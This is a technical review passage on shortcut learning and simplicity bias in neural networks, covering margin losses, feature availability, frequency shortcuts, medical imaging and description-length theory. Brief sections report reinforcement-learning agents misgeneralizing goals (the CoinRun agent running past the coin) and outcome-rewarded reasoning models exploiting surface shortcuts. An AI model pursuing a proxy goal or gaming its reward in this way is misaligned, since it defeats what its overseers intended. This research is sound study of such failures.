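A model that used only the core feature would give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues proved that, on this dataset, a linear model with fewer inputs than training examples must use only the core feature if it gives all those examples the same positive margin. They therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin gets too large. On Waterbirds, four such losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%.

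One of the four is the same output penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues used, so its success fits both explanations. Puli and colleagues argue that the starvation theory cannot explain why the penalty works on their linear data, because those data violate one of its assumptions. The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the baseline. In the CelebA task, a model must recognize blond hair in photos of celebrities, and gender is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues reported that the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 40.4% to 83.2%. Puli and colleagues got 72.8% from ordinary training after tuning the learning rate and weight decay, and 81.4% with the penalty.

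### Separating predictivity from availability

In both explanations so far, the network relies on the easy feature partly because that feature is large. The starvation theory combines size and predictivity into a single "strength". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies the two separately, using data generated in three steps.

1. Pick a label y of +1 or −1, then draw a shortcut value and a core value from normal distributions with means yμₛ and yμ_c. Both have variance 1, and within each class their correlation is 0.6.
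2. Multiply each value by a scale, then by a fixed random direction in a space of 100 dimensions.
3. Add the two resulting vectors to get the input.

A feature's mean determines its predictivity. The sign of a feature gives the right label 90% of the time if its mean is 1.28 and 85% if its mean is 1.04. A feature's scale determines its availability, since increasing the scale makes the feature larger in the input without adding information about the label. In another experiment, the researchers made a feature less available by passing it through a random network, so the trained network had to undo a nonlinear transformation to recover it.

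Some use of the shortcut is justified because it carries information that the core feature lacks. The researchers therefore compared each network with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible on the data. When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, that classifier gives the core value about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut value. It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone.

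Reliance measures how much more the network's answers follow the shortcut than the core feature, across a test grid of 900 combinations of the two values. It is 1 if the answers follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. For example, a classifier that agrees with the shortcut's sign on 90% of the grid and with the core feature's sign on 60% has a reliance of 0.6. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

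### Depth, nonlinearity and size

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, an eight-layer ReLU network relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut's scale was large enough, the network relied more on the shortcut even though the core feature was more predictive. In one case the shortcut bias was 0.53.

The bias toward the shortcut increased with network depth when the shortcut had 64 times the scale of the core feature and a predictivity of 0.85. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

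The result for linear networks seems to conflict with the result for the linear model that Puli and colleagues trained, but the experiments used different data and a different loss. The inputs that Hermann and colleagues generated contain only the two features, so a linear model cannot use noise to memorize exceptions. They also trained with squared error, which is lowest when the output equals the label and so does not favor ever larger margins. A fully trained linear model can make up for a smaller input by giving it a larger weight. The ReLU networks were biased under the same squared error, so their bias cannot come from a loss that favors ever larger margins.

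The researchers then turned each pair of values into an image of a circle and a square on a 224-by-224-pixel background. The circle's colour showed the shortcut value and the square's showed the core value. They varied the circle's area from 400 to 2,000 pixels and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. When the features were equally predictive, the shortcut bias grew with the circle's relative size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle even when it was less predictive.

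In one experiment on Waterbirds, the bird's predictivity was fixed at 0.99 while the background's was varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell sharply, much more than it would for the optimal classifier. If the background's predictivity is 0.9 and its errors are unrelated to the bird's, the bird is 11 times as likely as the background to be right when the two disagree, so the optimal classifier would still follow the bird.

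Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available. They also tested this by changing the pictures. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all raised accuracy on mismatched birds. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with only its last layer retrained was also sensitive to such changes. Some of these changes, such as adding noise, may also make the background less informative, so they isolate availability less cleanly than the circles do.

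Networks may also learn a more available feature instead of a more predictive one in parity tasks, where features computed from longer bit strings are less available. Paren combined a perfectly predictive parity with five shorter ones that each matched the label 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, transformers and fully connected networks both usually failed to learn the perfect feature when it had 10 or more bits, although both could learn a 16-bit parity on its own. The weaker features also added irrelevant bits to the input, so competition between features may not be the only reason for the failures.

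### A condition for which feature wins

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for when availability outweighs predictivity. They studied a very wide two-layer network with a fixed kernel and calculated how much its learned function changes when each feature is rescaled. In a linear network the two features have equal effects, whatever their scales. In a ReLU network, the direction of the bias is the sign of

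(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂),

where a is a feature's scale and μ is its mean. A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature, and a negative sign means a bias towards the less available one. The product aμ is how far the class average lies from zero in the input, so the network favours the feature along which the two classes are further apart.

In this example, the shortcut has predictivity 0.85 and mean 1.036, and the core feature has predictivity 0.90, mean 1.282 and scale 1.

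| Scale of shortcut | a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² | a₁ − a₂ | Favoured feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.34 | 0.1 | Core |
| 1.24 | about 0 | 0.24 | Neither |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.5 | Shortcut |

The shortcut therefore wins once its scale is more than about 1.24 (1.282/1.036) times that of the core feature. If the two are equally predictive, the one with the larger scale wins.

The condition gives only the direction of the bias, which could be too small to notice just above 1.24. The bias first appears in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure, and the derivation replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The derivation also assumes that examples of each class lie very close to their average, which would make both features almost perfectly predictive. Applying the condition to predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90 therefore extends it beyond the case for which the researchers derived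 it. The figure of 1.24 is best read as an illustration of the trade-off.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Besides a feature's size, its alignment with a large cluster of training examples can make it available. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied shortcuts that arise because most training examples belong to a few large clusters, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They used the neural tangent kernel, whose eigenfunctions are the patterns a network learns at separate speeds. For a linear network on clustered data, they proved that patterns aligned with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the clusters' centres are about equally far from zero. The network therefore learns these patterns faster.

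They also calculated the final weights under squared error, to see which patterns still matter after training. Suppose the clusters' centres are all at distance 1 from zero, in perpendicular directions, and let V be the average variance within clusters. The weight on the direction of a cluster that holds a share π of the data then has size

π/(V + π).

Large clusters have more influence only because the examples within clusters vary. For clusters with 45% and 5% of the data, the weights are 0.82 and 0.33 if the variation within clusters, V, is 0.1, but 0.998 and 0.98 if V = 0.001. Hermann and colleagues assumed very little variation, which is why they found no bias in their theoretical analysis of linear networks.

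Lim and colleagues then added the output penalty to the logistic loss. As the penalty gets stronger, the ratios between the weights approach those under squared error, which still favour the large clusters. If the loss is already squared error, the penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor and changes none of the network's answers. Controlling the margin therefore may not remove the preference for the shortcut.

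The drive for large margins is therefore not the only cause of shortcut learning, but this does not refute it as the explanation for the data that Puli and colleagues studied. In that data, the core input equals the label exactly, so minimizing squared error with more examples than inputs would put all the weight on the core input. In the clusters that Lim and colleagues studied, no direction matches the label exactly, and the best fit gives more influence to the large clusters. Photographs are probably more like these clusters, since no measurement of a bird takes exactly one value for each class. That would also fit the partial success of margin control on Waterbirds.

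The theorems by Puli and colleagues and the results by Lim and colleagues on eigenvalues, final weights and margin control apply only to linear models. For nonlinear networks, the evidence that the preference for the easy feature survives margin control comes from experiments. Using a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, Lim and colleagues measured a label's availability by how closely it aligns with the kernel's top eigenfunctions. The shortcut label was more available than the true one under cross-entropy, squared error and the output penalty.

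These experiments are weaker evidence than the proofs. The researchers chose each shortcut label after looking at the network's predictions. On Waterbirds, the label was "waterbird on water" against everything else, so it depends on the bird as well as the background. The network's test answers matched this label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%.

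The measure behaved as expected when the researchers used a patch in the corner of handwritten digits as a shortcut: the patch's availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 by 1 pixel to 7 by 7. The measure failed on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, where a network trained from scratch first called every picture a landbird, the more common class. The background label then had lower availability than the true label, even though the network's final answers were closer to the background label.

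### Pretraining and batch size

Availability also depends on what a network has already learned. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs, with 95% of the cats dark and 95% of the dogs light. Trained from scratch, the network relied more on fur colour than on species. When it started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, species was more available than colour, and the network mostly relied on species.

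The randomness of training may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that a network trained on Colored MNIST learned the colour first but later relied more on the digit. Smaller batches reduced its shortcut bias, while noise added to the images increased it. They also proved that gradient descent on all the examples at once favours the shortcut in the long run, while small batches favour the core feature. But the proof assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features, so it does not explain how the part for the core feature forms. The XOR theorem by LaBonte and Muthukumar supports the opposite conclusion when exceptions are very rare, but it covers only a limited number of training steps.

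## Shortcuts in photographs and language

Networks also rely on shortcuts that nobody deliberately put in the data, but few studies of these shortcuts measure whether they are simpler than the core feature. Many assume the shortcut is simpler because the network used it, which is circular. Two other explanations often fit equally well. The shortcut may occur with the label so often that relying on it gives accurate predictions. Or the shortcut and the core feature may give the same answer in every training example, so the data don't determine which one the network should learn. Simplicity can then determine which one it uses, but so can anything else that makes one feature easier to use.

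### Texture and shape

Texture was for several years the standard example of a shortcut in photographs. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and neural networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane covered in clocks. People mostly identified the object by its shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly relied on texture.

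Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find several faults in that experiment. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence across the picture received more evidence of texture. The texture also carried colours and pieces of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

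Their own test weakens one cue at a time. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape. A smoothing filter that preserves edges weakens the texture. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change, measured on 800 pictures in 16 classes. CLIP is a model trained on images paired with captions.

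| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, but their comparison is uneven. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The two experiments are also compatible, because a network could follow texture when the cues conflict and still manage without it when the other cues agree.

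Neither experiment measures how simple texture or shape is. The two ResNet-50s in the table share an architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on images from other domains, the networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A fixed preference for texture would not produce this pattern. The pattern fits better with networks using whatever predicts the label in their data, although texture may also be a simpler cue for farmland than for dogs.

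### Recognizing a class from a few image frequencies

A network can recognize some classes from a small part of the image's frequency spectrum. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes for their 2023 paper *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from the pictures, ranked the frequencies by how much the loss rose, and kept only the top 5%. The network still recognized 80% of the zebras, down from 96%, but only 2% of the oxen and none of the wagons. When they kept only the zebra frequencies in pictures of other classes, the network called 12% of them zebras. They call such a set of frequencies a frequency shortcut. The network also labelled a person in zebra-print clothes a zebra with 99.8% confidence.

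These shortcuts need not involve low image frequencies. In an experiment with synthetic images, researchers gave one of four classes waves from a single frequency band and varied which band they used. The network learned that class first even when the band was the highest. Among the real photographs, zebra pictures have more energy than other classes at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures have less at nearly all frequencies. The network learned to pick out both classes early in training.

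This energy comparison uses only the data, so it avoids the circularity. It measures how distinctive a class's average amplitudes are, which is not quite the same as how complex a function must be to recognize the class. But it fits Ricci and colleagues' finding that networks learn amplitude before phase.

A high image frequency can be easy for a network to use. Suppose a row of pixels across a striped animal has the repeating values 1, 0, 1, 0. A filter that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it gives 1, −1, 1, −1. A ReLU turns this into 1, 0, 1, 0, and the average is 0.5. Shifting the stripes by one pixel leaves the average unchanged, halving their contrast halves it, and a plain grey row gives 0. One filter, one ReLU and one average are therefore enough to measure the stripes. Like the checkerboard detector, this detector has a low function frequency although it responds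 to a high image frequency. Recognizing the animal by its outline would require combining many edges in the right arrangement.

High image frequencies are weak in most photographs and so less available, but a zebra's stripes are strong.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, extended the search for frequency shortcuts to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method tries random combinations of frequencies and keeps those that give the lowest loss for a class. Each of six stages keeps 60% of the remaining frequencies, which leaves about 5% of the spectrum. They found shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. The most extreme case was the class "window screen", where a ResNet-18 recognized 66% of the ordinary pictures and 94% of the pictures filtered to the selected frequencies.

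Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on ordinary photographs and on photographs with noise, blur or weather effects. They had lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which have different textures. The model most prone to using shortcuts, a compact transformer, scored 57.7% on corrupted photographs, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. Frequency shortcuts therefore reduce accuracy only when the test changes the texture.

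Accuracy on filtered pictures can also exaggerate a network's reliance on a shortcut. In the 2023 study, a ResNet-18 trained on pictures with altered textures recognized 98% of the filtered Siamese cats, but it also called 55% of the other filtered pictures Siamese cats, because the filter itself pushed pictures towards that class. Even when a network can recognize a class from a few frequencies alone, it may still use the rest of an ordinary picture.

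### Low image frequencies and backgrounds

The class of a tissue sample, fabric or ground surface depends mainly on fine patterns, but networks can still rely on coarse shading. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, from June 2026, tested this by removing the lowest frequencies from training and test images. The in-distribution accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose by up to 10%. On tissue samples, for example, it rose from 84% to 88%. Like the 95% feature in the experiment by Shah and colleagues, this shortcut lowers accuracy even when training and test data come from the same distribution.

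Fog mostly alters low image frequencies, and it cut the accuracy of the ordinary networks by up to 70%. Removing those frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. But the resulting networks relied more on fine detail, which made them more sensitive to corruption at high frequencies. Fog also disturbs some fine detail, so their accuracy in fog stayed well below their accuracy on clear images. Under blur, removing low frequencies helped in some cases and hurt in others. On satellite images and pictures of galaxies, removing them lowered in-distribution accuracy by about 1% and raised accuracy under corruption by 3% to 7%.

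The same study tested whether networks relied on backgrounds, using NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in settings such as grass, rock and water. The researchers trained networks on photographs from four settings and tested them on another. Removing low image frequencies raised accuracy by up to 8%, which suggests that the networks had relied on smooth parts of the background.

The study measures how much networks rely on low image frequencies, but it relies on the theories of Shah and colleagues and of Pezeshki and colleagues for the claim that these frequencies are simple. A strong rival explanation is that networks use low frequencies because they are more available, since they make up most of the energy in a photograph. After removing them, the researchers rescaled the images to a standard amount of variation, which amplified the remaining detail in the network's input.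 That alone could explain part of the gain. Spectral bias does not settle which explanation is right, because it concerns the frequencies of the function a network learns, not those of the image.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* measures simplicity bias in large models, specifically versions of CLIP. It blends one picture into another within a single band of image frequencies and records how much the model's output changes. The measure of simplicity bias is the model's sensitivity to low frequencies divided by its sensitivity to high ones. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function in a CLIP model based on ResNet-50 raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely by reducing the sensitivity to high frequencies. An older measure based on total variation barely changed.

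Models with a higher ratio did better on out-of-distribution tests and against adversarial examples made for other networks, but worse against attacks aimed directly at them. The out-of-distribution result seems to conflict with the texture study, where less reliance on low frequencies improved accuracy. The difference may be due to the CLIP tests mostly using objects and animals, whose coarse shape is informative.

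The ratio also gives "simple" an unusual meaning. A network that relies on a smooth background counts as simple, while one that relies on zebra stripes counts as complex, even though a single filter can detect the stripes. The results are therefore evidence more about coarse and fine image content than about simple and complex functions.

### Chest X-rays and shortcuts that are hard to learn

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) measured both how much a network relied on a shortcut in medical images and how easy the shortcut was to learn. The network was trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so many of the positive images show one. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for patients without.

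The study measured how easy an image was for the network by its prediction depth. At each layer, the image was classified by the labels of the training images with the most similar internal signals. Prediction depth is the layer after which this classification stops changing, so easy images have a low depth. The average depth was 53 on data where every patient with the condition had a drain and 75 on data where none did. The drain is therefore easier for the network to use than the lung. But the drain also occurs very often with the diagnosis, so these results do not show whether the network relies on it because it is easy to use or because it co-occurs with the diagnosis. Patients with drains may also differ from other patients in other ways.

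A controlled experiment in the same paper does separate the two. Murali and colleagues joined two pictures, one above the other, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. They measured how difficult each kind of picture was on its own, trained a ResNet-18 on the joined images, and then blanked out the shortcut. Average prediction depths are in brackets.

| Core feature | Shortcut | Accuracy without the shortcut |
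|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |

When the shortcut was harder than the core feature, the network ignored it. Co-occurrence cannot explain the difference, because every shortcut was perfectly predictive, and in every row the training data were equally consistent with using either feature. This is good evidence that when two features are equally predictive, their relative ease can determine which one a network uses. The result for the white patch is less clear, because its accuracy varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

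Shortcuts that a network ignores are hard to find in real data, partly because they cause no errors for anyone to notice. The known shortcuts are therefore a biased sample, and they make shortcuts in general look easier to learn than they are.

How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a white patch whose position indicates whether a digit is even or odd. A fully connected network can learn this shortcut, but a network that ignores the positions of image patches cannot.

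*Complexity Matters* (2024) varied a shortcut's complexity and its correlation with the label. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. It formed separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the core feature, and it kept the shortcut even after it had fully learned the core feature, as in the XOR simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar.

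### Unequal accuracy in balanced data

Even without a shortcut, an easy group of examples can also gain at the expense of a harder one. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) compared two groups of equal size. They measured the difference in accuracy between the groups twice, first with a separate network trained on each group and then with one network trained on both. The amplification factor is the second difference divided by the first.

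In one test, the easy group required telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard group required telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Across 30 such tasks, training on both groups together multiplied the accuracy gap between them by 1.19 for a ResNet-18 and by 0.84 for LeNet, a small older network. A gap of 10 percentage points under separate training would become about 12 points with the ResNet-18 and 8 with LeNet. But LeNet and the other simple models had low accuracy overall, which may explain why they did not widen the gap.

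The effect also appeared in photographs of people. Bell and Sagun trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces, with equal numbers of images and the same age distribution for each annotated race. The network was least accurate on faces annotated as black. In all but one comparison, the accuracy gap between these faces and those of another group was larger than when a separate network was trained on each group. For faces annotated as white, the gaps were smaller than with separate training. On pictures of household objects, joint training widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and the rest, although the mix of objects differed between income groups.

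Equal group sizes rule out the usual explanation that one group is underrepresented. But Bell and Sagun measured a group's difficulty by the network's accuracy on it, and poor images or unreliable labels can lower accuracy just as a complex rule can. Two of their results also fit a simplicity explanation poorly. Stronger weight decay had almost no effect on the factor. A penalty that held the network's slope near a chosen value brought the factor below 1 at every value tried, including low values meant to favour simpler functions. If a preference for simplicity widens the gap, those low values should have widened it further.

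### Word overlap and reasoning in language models

The best-known language shortcut comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. BERT, an early transformer language model, did well on the standard test but usually answered that the second sentence in such pairs followed from the first.

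Checking for shared words is plausibly simpler than working out who paid whom, since it ignores word order, but the study did not measure this. Another possible explanation is that the training data contained many more examples that fit the overlap rule than broke it. Adding more examples that broke the rule corrected most of the errors, so BERT was able to learn the distinction.

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to large language models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. A model trained this way might solve a mathematics problem by recognizing its wording or variable names instead of working through its logic. The paper defines a feature's complexity as the number of examples needed to learn it, and assumes that shortcuts need far fewer than reasoning does. It also assumes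 that reasoning does not help predict the reward in training once the shortcut is known.

From these assumptions, they argue that training favours a model based on the shortcut. They then derive a lower limit on its expected loss on new kinds of problem:

loss ≥ (1 − η)δ,

where η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut agrees with correct reasoning, and δ is the least loss on the others. If η = 0.9 and δ = 1, the loss is at least 0.1, however many more problems of the same types the model sees. But the derivation assumes that the model uses only the shortcut. The paper therefore explains what would follow from a preference for simple features but gives no independent evidence of one.

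Their experiment has a similar weakness. It changes the rules of a mathematics problem and treats reciting the standard rules as the simple shortcut. But a language model has seen the standard rules far more often than the altered ones, so frequency would also explain why it recites them.

Belrose and colleagues measured simplicity in language models and found that the models learn simple token statistics first. This order of learning does not show that a trained model will rely on a simple cue.

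### The agent that ran past the coin

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also learn the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

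*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided monsters and lava.

"Go right" is shorter to state than "find the coin and go to it", and Langosco and colleagues write that it appears easier to learn, but they did not measure this. Both goals also earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. Simplicity may explain why the agent learned to go right when both goals earned the same reward, but the rewards were equal because of how the levels were designed.

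The agent's actor, which chooses the moves, and its critic, which predicts the reward, learned different substitutes for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 trials that reached the wall, but the critic's prediction was highest just in front of the wall. Explaining this by simplicity would therefore require a reason why different features were simplest for the two parts.

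Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese itself was a more reliable guide.

Another maze experiment fits a simplicity explanation better. The agent learned to reach a yellow line, and the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A weighted sum of the red, green and blue values at a single pixel can pick out yellow, whereas telling a line from a gem requires comparing several pixels. Colour is therefore simpler by linear decodability, but the researchers did not test whether the agent followed it for that reason.

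## How the amount of data decides between shortcut and robust feature

Some of the networks described so far dropped a shortcut after seeing enough exceptions, while others kept it. To predict which will happen, Marty and colleagues propose that a network ends up using the feature that gives the shortest total description of its training data. This description includes the model, which takes a fixed number of bits, and corrections to its errors, which take more bits as examples are added. A larger dataset can therefore justify a more complex model. If this is right, simplicity bias does harm when there is too little data to justify the robust feature, and helps when it keeps the network from using complex cues that hold only in the training data.

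### Model cost and label cost

Averaged over datasets of N examples, the total description length is

L(p) + N × E[−log₂ p(y|x)],

where L(p) is the model cost and E denotes the average over inputs and their labels. Part of the cost per label is unavoidable, because even a model that knew the true probabilities would need some bits if the labels were partly random. This part is the same for every model, so it does not affect which is cheapest. The rest is the excess D(p), the extra bits per label that p needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. The best model is therefore the one that minimizes

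L(p) + N × D(p).

As N grows, each model's cost follows a straight line that starts at L(p) and rises by D(p) per example. A crude rule starts low and rises steeply, while a complex, accurate one starts high and rises slowly. If model 1 is simpler and model 2 more accurate, their lines cross at

N* = (L₂ − L₁)/(D₁ − D₂).

Below N* the simpler model is cheaper, and above it the more accurate one is.

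### An example with three models

The table compares three models using made-up numbers. The shortcut model takes 200 bits to state and has 0.30 excess bits per label, close to the 0.29 for the background rule on Waterbirds. The robust model takes 2,000 bits to state and has 0.05 excess bits per label. The third model takes 20,000 bits and has no excess, because it uses every informative cue in the training data.

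| Training examples | Shortcut model | Robust model | All-cues model | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,050 | 20,000 | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 2,500 | 20,000 | Robust |
| 100,000 | 30,200 | 7,000 | 20,000 | Robust |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 52,000 | 20,000 | All cues |

The robust model becomes preferable to the shortcut above 1,800/0.25 = 7,200 examples, and the all-cues model becomes preferable to the robust one above 18,000/0.05 = 360,000.

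More data can therefore stop a network from relying on a simple shortcut, but even more data can lead it to rely on a complex cue that is just as unreliable. Marty and colleagues consider data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, in which the same cue can indicate different labels. A model that can identify an image's environment can use associations that hold only there. It makes the best possible predictions on the training distribution but can fail in a new environment. Between the two crossing points, simplicity bias protects the network from relying on these associations, and limiting the amount of data would too.

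This middle range may not exist. If the robust model took more than 16,700 bits to describe, it would never give the shortest total description of model and data, and the learner would go straight from the shortcut to the all-cues model at 66,000 examples. The kind of data matters as well as the amount. If more varied examples raised the shortcut's excess from 0.30 to 0.60 bits per example, the robust model would give a shorter total description than the shortcut at about 3,300 examples instead of 7,200.

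### Prequential coding

Applying the formula to a real network requires a value for L(p). Marty and colleagues estimate it with prequential coding, which Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, the untrained network and the training procedure, but only the sender has the labels.

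1. The sender transmits a first block of labels, using the untrained network's predictions as the code.
2. Both train the network on the labels sent so far, and so obtain the same weights.
3. The sender transmits the next block using the new predictions, which take fewer bits if they are better.
4. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network.

The sender never transmits weights, yet the receiver ends up with both the labels and the model. Blier and Ollivier used this method to encode the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, about 2% of what guessing would take. Their network reached 99.5% test accuracy.

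To estimate the cost of the model alone, Marty and colleagues subtract the bits that the final network would need for the same labels:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [−log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before i and p_N is the final one. For example, suppose a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 1,000 examples, 0.5 for the next 1,000 and 0.1 from then on. Its model cost is 900 + 400 = 1,300 bits. A simple model, by this measure, is one that the network learns from few examples.

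### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a variant of Colored MNIST with the same two classes of digits. The images come from two environments. In one, digits 0–4 are green and 5–9 are red, and in the other the colours are reversed.

In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always predicted it. In the second, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They replaced the rightmost column of pixels in each image with a watermark, one of 50 random patterns assigned to the image's environment. The watermark reveals the environment, and together with the colour it determines the label exactly, but a network has to learn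 100 patterns to use it.

To find each feature's model cost, they trained networks on data with everything except that feature shuffled. They measured the cost per label on test data with all the features intact. They also included partly trained versions of each model, which have a lower model cost but a higher cost per label. For each dataset size, their prediction was the candidate with the lowest total cost.

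Separately, they trained ordinary networks on the full images at many dataset sizes. They measured reliance on each feature with a shuffling test like the one Shah and colleagues used. The observed transition was the dataset size at which shuffling the second feature began to hurt performance more than shuffling the first.

In the first experiment, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit when they had more. In the second, they relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark with more data. When the researchers varied the noise in the features and the number of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed transitions had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee. As the formula implies, noise in a feature made networks stop relying on it sooner,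 and a larger set of watermarks delayed the switch to them.

The networks changed features gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their choice of candidate models, each of which uses only one kind of feature. Near a transition, a network may combine part of the complex feature with what is left of the simple one. Averaging the two models, weighted by their total description lengths, would not smooth the jump much. In the invented example, the crossing point is at 7,200 examples. By 7,300, the robust model's total description length is 25 bits shorter, which would already give it odds of about 33 million to one.

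### How much is true by definition

Model cost here measures learning speed in the same kind of network whose behaviour the theory is meant to predict. The claim that networks prefer features with a low model cost is therefore close to saying that they prefer features they learn quickly. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) used description length to compare the rules that sequence models prefer, and likewise notes that description length captures learning speed.

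The researchers measured each feature in isolation and used those measurements to predict the dataset size at which a network would switch features when they appeared together. If learning the colour had removed the gradient needed to learn the digit, as in gradient starvation, networks could have kept relying on the colour far beyond the predicted size.

The subtraction also needs justifying. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same method but calls it a crude, non-rigorous estimate. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later justified it in part by proving that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected result of the subtraction is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The code used to measure that length gives short descriptions to weights that the training procedure often produces,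 so it measures simplicity for a particular learner. The proof assumes that many different sets of labels could have led to the same weights, which fails under strong memorization. It also gives only an upper bound on each model's description length, while the crossing point depends on the difference between two models' description lengths.

Yang and colleagues also tested the quantity on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where it had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. An earlier measure of how much information the weights hold about the training data had a correlation of only 0.08.

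A study of transformers avoids the circularity by measuring complexity separately. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of tasks, such as draws from urns with different proportions of coloured balls. A model can memorize the urns, or it can estimate the proportions from each sequence, which also works for new urns. The researchers measured the complexity K of each strategy by compressing its code and data with standard programs. They then modelled the log odds in favour of memorizing as

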